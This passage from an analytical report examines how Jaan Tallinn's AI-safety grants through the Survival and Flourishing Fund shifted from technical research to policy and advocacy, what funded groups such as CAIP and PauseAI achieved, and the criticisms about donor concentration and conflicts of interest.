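By the same rule, about 16% of Moskovitz's money was for policy, so the combined round was 19% policy. His arrival cannot explain much of the fall in Tallinn's policy giving. He took over part of the funding for a few groups, but most of the $5.5 million drop came from six American organisations that Tallinn backed in 2025 and that are not on the 2026 list: the AI Policy Institute, RAND's centre, the Action Fund, Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and the Secure AI Project. Together they were listed for $4.8 million in 2025. The 2026 list doesn't show whether they applied, and some may have had enough money from elsewhere.

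Meanwhile, grants to other policy groups rose. The Legal Safety Lab, a Dutch foundation, went from $101,000 to $771,000, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience from $565,000 to $1.1 million. PauseAI and its German branch went from nothing to just over $1.0 million. This matches the shift in focus from legislators to the public that Tallinn had described to Manifold that April. Because Recommenders did the evaluating, the match doesn't show that his views drove the grants, but it is the closest the grants come to following something he had said.

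Tallinn's funding for organisations that openly want a pause in AI development is still small. It was about $139,000 in 2023 and $54,000, for MIRI, in 2024. In 2025 it was $1.6 million for MIRI, all of it conditional on outside donations, and in 2026 it was $1.0 million for PauseAI. In each of the last two rounds, this was less than 5% of his total.

Survival and Flourishing Fund also planned three theme rounds for 2026, separate from the main round, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It planned to give $2 million to $4 million in each and expected to announce the results by the end of November. In late November, its list showed no grants from these rounds. If all three go ahead as planned and little of the money is for AI policy, Tallinn's policy share for the year will drop from 22% to between 16% and 19%.

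### Did technical research lose money?

Recorded funding for technical research has fallen since 2023. It rose from $3.0 million in 2021 to $5.5 million in 2022 and $16.9 million in 2023, then fell to $9.0 million in 2024 and $6.6 million in 2025, before rising slightly to $7.5 million in 2026. Including the Topos Institute, which does mathematics, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, would raise the figures without changing the pattern.

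Funding for the leading recipients of the early 2023 round also fell. Redwood has had no recommendation from an SFF round since. FAR AI's funding fell from $3.1 million in that round to $383,000 in 2024, and METR's fell from $3.2 million to $204,000. METR's funding rose again to $2.2 million in 2026, but $1.4 million of that was a Matching Pledge.

Between 2022 and 2025, Tallinn's funding for technical research rose by about $1.1 million and his funding for policy rose by about $11.3 million, so most of the growth in policy came from a larger budget. Between 2023 and 2025, however, policy funding rose by $8.3 million while technical funding fell by $10.3 million, which is closer to a swap. 2022 is probably the fairer starting point, because the 2023 figure is exceptional, with three recipients accounting for so much of it.

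Matching Pledges complicate this, because about half of the technical money in both 2025 and 2026 depended on outside donations, compared with 13% of the policy money in 2025 and 30% in 2026. A larger share of the technical money might therefore never arrive. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the Recommenders trusted technical groups less, since applicants chose whether to ask for a match. Unconditional grants for technical research came to $3.4 million in 2025 and $3.8 million in 2026, both less than in 2022. Policy's share of the unconditional money was about 45% in 2025 and 21% in 2026.

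### What the list leaves out

Recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) cover roughly four fifths of the endpoint grants that Tallinn reported for 2021 to 2024. In 2024, they fell about $12 million short of his reported total. He will also contribute at least $5 million to a prize, now advertised by SFF, for AI companies that inspect each other's security before releasing models.

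Tallinn's policy funding rose from 2022 to 2024 even if all the unlisted money in 2022 went to policy. In that case, the 2022 policy total would have been $6.5 million, well below the $11.8 million listed for 2024. It is less certain that policy's share of his giving rose. Depending on where the unlisted money went, the share could have been anywhere from 8% to 28% in 2022 and from 23% to 46% in 2024. A rise is much more likely than not, but the ranges overlap. Grants recommended late in one year may also be paid in the next, which makes comparisons with his annual totals less exact.

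Most grants are for "general support", so recipients can spend them on any of their work. This report classifies the Center for AI Safety as technical because it does research and trains researchers, but it also organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Tallinn signed. Classifying it as policy instead would raise policy's share of the 2024 main round from 41% to 46%.

Tallinn was due to give MIRI $823,000 through SFF in 2020, when MIRI was mainly a research institute. By the time of the $1.6 million in 2025, it was campaigning for a treaty. Part of the shift in his giving may therefore come from changes within groups he already funded, which a list of names and amounts can't show.

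## What recipients achieved and what critics say

Five of the groups that Tallinn funded give some idea of what his policy money achieved: a lobbying group, a pollster, a team of forecasters, an advocacy group that closed and a protest movement. These examples can't show how much difference his shift toward policy made, because Tallinn was rarely the only donor, much of the evidence comes from the groups themselves, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the groups. His share of their budgets is also mostly guesswork. He has said that about half of his giving is missing from SFF's list, although his annual totals suggest that the missing share is closer to a fifth.

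### California's SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, with Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. The co-sponsors supplied much of the bill's detail and support. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced it, might have written some AI bill without them, since he had been attending discussions about AI in San Francisco the year before. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

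Tallinn was probably one of the Action Fund's main donors. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the group's lobbying expenses at $490,000 in 2024 and $420,000 in 2025. His 2024 grants were more than five times that year's lobbying expenses, though such groups also have costs other than lobbying. Most of the money probably came too late to be used on SB 1047, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund held its main 2024 round in the second half of the year. The $600,000 from 2023 is the only large grant that clearly arrived in time.

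A year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Encode and the Secure AI Project, both of which Tallinn funded in 2025, were among its co-sponsors. The State Senate press release on the bill also quotes the head of the Omidyar Network, a large philanthropic organisation, and the founder of a company that serves developers of AI agents, so support went well beyond Tallinn's recipients. The campaign for SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 pass, but SB 53 may also have succeeded mainly because it required less.

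### A pollster and a forecast

The AI Policy Institute tries to influence legislators by showing them that voters want AI regulated. When a politician quotes a poll, it is hard to tell whether the poll changed the politician's mind or only supported a position they already held. If Tallinn is right that people dislike AI but rarely think about it, polls may also record strong opinions that hardly affect how people vote.

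By October 2026, public support for regulating AI seemed to matter in elections. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a pro-AI campaign group that was struggling because voters wanted regulation. The institute had been measuring public support for regulation since 2023, but this doesn't mean it helped create that support.

The link between money and result is clearer for the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027" in April 2025. The scenario describes how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the systems they build. A commenter on Jaan Tallinn's 2024 overview thanked him and said the project had got started "in significant part" because of him. The $2.0 million recommendation came months after publication, so it mostly helped the project continue. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a former OpenAI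 researcher already known for his forecasts, and he might have found another backer, though perhaps not as quickly.

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the forecast "AI 2027". A year later, however, Tallinn thought that efforts to persuade officials had made little progress with the Trump administration.

### The group that ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It wanted Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a small government office block a model's release if the audit was inadequate. Tallinn supported it through SFF.

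In a May 2025 fundraising appeal, CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have funded customer checks at laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe did not expect a big law soon. He thought Congress had panicked about AI in spring 2023 but had no concrete proposal to turn to, and he wanted one ready for the next scare.

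CAIP closed before it could test that plan. It needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left. According to Green-Lowe, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call the year before, but its funding fell by more than half in 2025. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and Scott Alexander were among those who turned it down. SFF had announced that it would put limits on grants to 501(c)(4) organisations, the American tax category for nonprofits that can lobby freely. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported soon afterwards that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding.

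CAIP's own problems, rather than advocacy itself, may have put funders off. It had hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two founding members left early amid disagreements about direction. SFF's limit still allowed some support for groups with the same tax status, and later that year it recommended $772,000 for the Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode. However, some funders told Green-Lowe that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer.

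### PauseAI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.0 million for PauseAI Global and its German branch. It is too early to judge the results because the fund planned to pay its main-round grants between September and the end of 2026.

The small 2023 grant for Holly Elmore's moratorium campaign, $88,900, has had longer to show results. Elmore went on to lead PauseAI US, a separate organisation, which by 2025 had more than 15 local groups and had held over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. That is a lot of activity for a grant of this size, although other donors contributed and Elmore would quite possibly have kept campaigning without Tallinn's money.

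Meetings are a weak measure of success. Green-Lowe said that when CAIP talked to congressional staff about a ban or pause, it got "blank stares" and the meetings soon ended. He was defending CAIP's more moderate proposal, and a protest movement also tries to reach voters. But if he is right, PauseAI needs to change what the public demands before many legislators will listen.

### Depending on one donor

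A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that most large funders own shares in AI companies or are close to people who do, which makes them reluctant to fund anything that would slow those companies down. The commenter praised Tallinn as an exception for funding CAIP even though he had invested in Anthropic. If this is right, the groups that most want to slow AI have few other funders to turn to when Tallinn stops funding them.

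Tallinn hasn't promised recipients much continuity. When a reader of his 2024 overview asked whether he had an endgame for his giving, he replied that he had no plan. He said he wasn't sure how soon powerful AI would arrive, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to spend it on.

Matching Pledges are meant to reduce this dependence, and for some groups they probably do. GovAI chose to receive 25 cents from Tallinn for every outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million elsewhere to collect its full $696,000 pledge. Tallinn would then supply a fifth of the combined sum. MIRI chose a one-to-one match, which makes his share half.

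The six American groups that dropped off the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list in 2026 had hardly used the Matching Pledge scheme. The fund lists only one such pledge among them in 2025, $22,000 for RAND's centre. They had therefore received the least encouragement to find other donors before this funding stopped.

### Present harms and distant ones

Some critics think Tallinn is worried about the wrong dangers. In 2023 the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the term TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *P(doom)*, Mathur (2026) describes their argument that these movements grew out of the same traditions and assumptions. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) calls the industry's claims about superintelligence speculative hype based on cult-like beliefs,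 and objects that public debate treats many conclusions drawn from them as settled.

Advances in AI have made it hard to dismiss very capable systems as hype, but they don't settle whether such systems are likely to kill everyone, or how much attention this danger deserves compared with the harm that AI already does. Politico warned in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that a focus on catastrophe could crowd out other worries. The article was mainly about Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was financed mostly by Moskovitz and was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices.

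The criticism is more convincing about attention than about money. If Tallinn stopped worrying about extinction, he probably wouldn't give those millions to research on biased algorithms instead. Congressional staff, however, have very little time for AI, so a meeting about extinction may replace one about something else. CAIP did hold panels for staff on more immediate issues, such as AI in music and education. But Green-Lowe said the panels were mainly a way to meet people who didn't know his group, and were also useful for teaching staff about the risks of AI.

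Tallinn's best answer to these critics is the Fairness Track. Its 2025 Recommenders included Irene Solaiman and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who both work on AI's effects on society. The Recommenders directed $170,000 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, a lab that no other track supported.

But the track directed only $1.8 million in 2025, about 5% of the round and less than SFF had expected. More than a third of its money went to GovAI, FAR AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, all already established in AI safety. Applications flagged for fairness received far more, $14.3 million in total. But applicants chose their own flags, and $10.7 million of the total went to applications also flagged for freedom.

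### Is the movement manufactured?

Opponents of regulation say donors like Tallinn have created public fear of AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or moratoriums. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and says these donors have together spent more than $1 billion.

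The hostility continued in September 2026, when, according to Mathur, an account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with a caption saying the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors pay for a large part of the organised movement. CAIP could hardly have collapsed so quickly if funding were spread more widely. But the $1 billion includes money for research on the risks as well as campaigning. Tallinn's policy grants through SFF total about $42 million over six years, and some of that paid for think tanks little known to the public.

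The other side also has rich donors. According to Green-Lowe, Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, about fifty times what the Action Fund spent. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But Hashim and Irwin reported that it raised nothing in the third quarter of 2026, while AI safety PACs had become a major source of campaign money. Leading the Future's limited success suggests that a few large donations are not enough to produce public opinion.

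The critics have a better case about secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action, an AI safety campaign group, for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing the donors. Tallinn's grants through SFF are much easier to trace, because SFF publishes who paid whom and how much. SFF is less open about who chose the recipients, since three of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous.

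A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal who worked in government relations said that efforts to link safety groups to their funders had also made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. Green-Lowe believed that journalists had become less interested in the movement's funding and more interested in its proposals, though Sacks made his accusation six months later.

### Too little advocacy or too much

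People who want to slow AI often complain that even sympathetic donors underfund advocacy. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argued that grassroots groups had received far less than other parts of AI safety and needed money within weeks, because the chance to slow AI would probably not last long. Gates had founded a grassroots group, so this is partly an appeal on behalf of former colleagues. But there is some support for the argument. A former CAIP employee estimated in 2025 that about 2.5% of AI safety spending went to direct advocacy, or roughly $20 million out of $800 million a year, though the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 15%.

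Tallinn's much higher policy share doesn't contradict this, because that category includes think tanks, journalism and governance research. Most of the money in it doesn't fund lobbying or protests.

Other people in AI safety worry that advocacy will backfire. It could turn AI into a partisan issue or lock in a badly designed law, since Congress seldom repeals laws. A clumsy group could also alienate officials whom a better one might have persuaded. Advocates reply that AI is becoming a political issue whatever they do, and that a law can include an expiry date. That is a good answer to someone who wants to stay out of politics, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether a particular group will do more good than harm.

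Tallinn has the same difficulty. He has said that "sign uncertainty", or not knowing whether something will help or hurt, is "a recurring discussion topic in SFF round debates". Recommenders can publicly disown a recommendation they object to, and in 2025 at least one did so for two recipients, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology. Nobody publicly disowned the recommendations for MIRI, Encode or the Action Fund, either because the Recommenders had few serious objections to these groups or because they kept their objections private.

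In 2026 SFF's partner company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The company can refuse to help carry out a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company expects to consult the panel more often if AI makes the world more chaotic.

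### A small circle

The panel may make grants safer, but it also supports the complaint that a small group decides who gets money. The company invited organisations that it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed to be named, and five others did not. Panel members can comment on groups that compete with them for the same money, and only the company's staff and the Funders see who made each comment.

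The panel can't block a grant, although early messages to Speculators and Recommenders wrongly suggested that it could. Its opinions may still influence both groups, because the company usually tells them how many panel members were for and against a proposal.

The 2025 recommendation to fund MIRI looks like a more obvious conflict of interest, since its leaders, Bourgon and Soares, were both Recommenders. SFF's announcement of the 2025 round doesn't set out a conflict-of-interest rule, but the late 2021 round had one. Recommenders declared their conflicts, and the group voted on them. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise had to stay out of the discussion and could not direct money to it.

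If the same rule applied in 2025, Bourgon and Soares could not have given anything to MIRI, their employer. There is no sign that they did. Both were on the Main Track, and almost all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track.

The rule has limits. Recommenders work together for months and can talk outside the meetings, so they may be reluctant to mark down a colleague's organisation. A Recommender who stands aside also does their organisation little harm if another Recommender is enthusiastic about it.

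The circle around Tallinn's funding is small. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, were Recommenders in late 2021, and both organisations have received millions from Tallinn. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Main Track Recommender in 2025, was the first executive director of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. Zvi Mowshowitz was a Recommender in 2024 and 2025 and received a $200,000 gift through the Initiative Committee. One of the 2021 Recommenders later wrote that relationships and reputations within effective altruism had strongly influenced that round, although SFF has no formal connection with the movement.

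Some overlap is hard to avoid, because people who know enough to judge these applications often work in the field. SFF has also tried to bring in others. In 2021 Tallinn chose a pool of candidates and picked the final group partly at random, aiming for a range of views and a mix of old and new members. For 2026 SFF publicly asked people to suggest Recommenders, including for its rounds on climate change and animal welfare. Those newcomers will have much smaller budgets and will not evaluate applications to the main round, where most of the AI policy money is.
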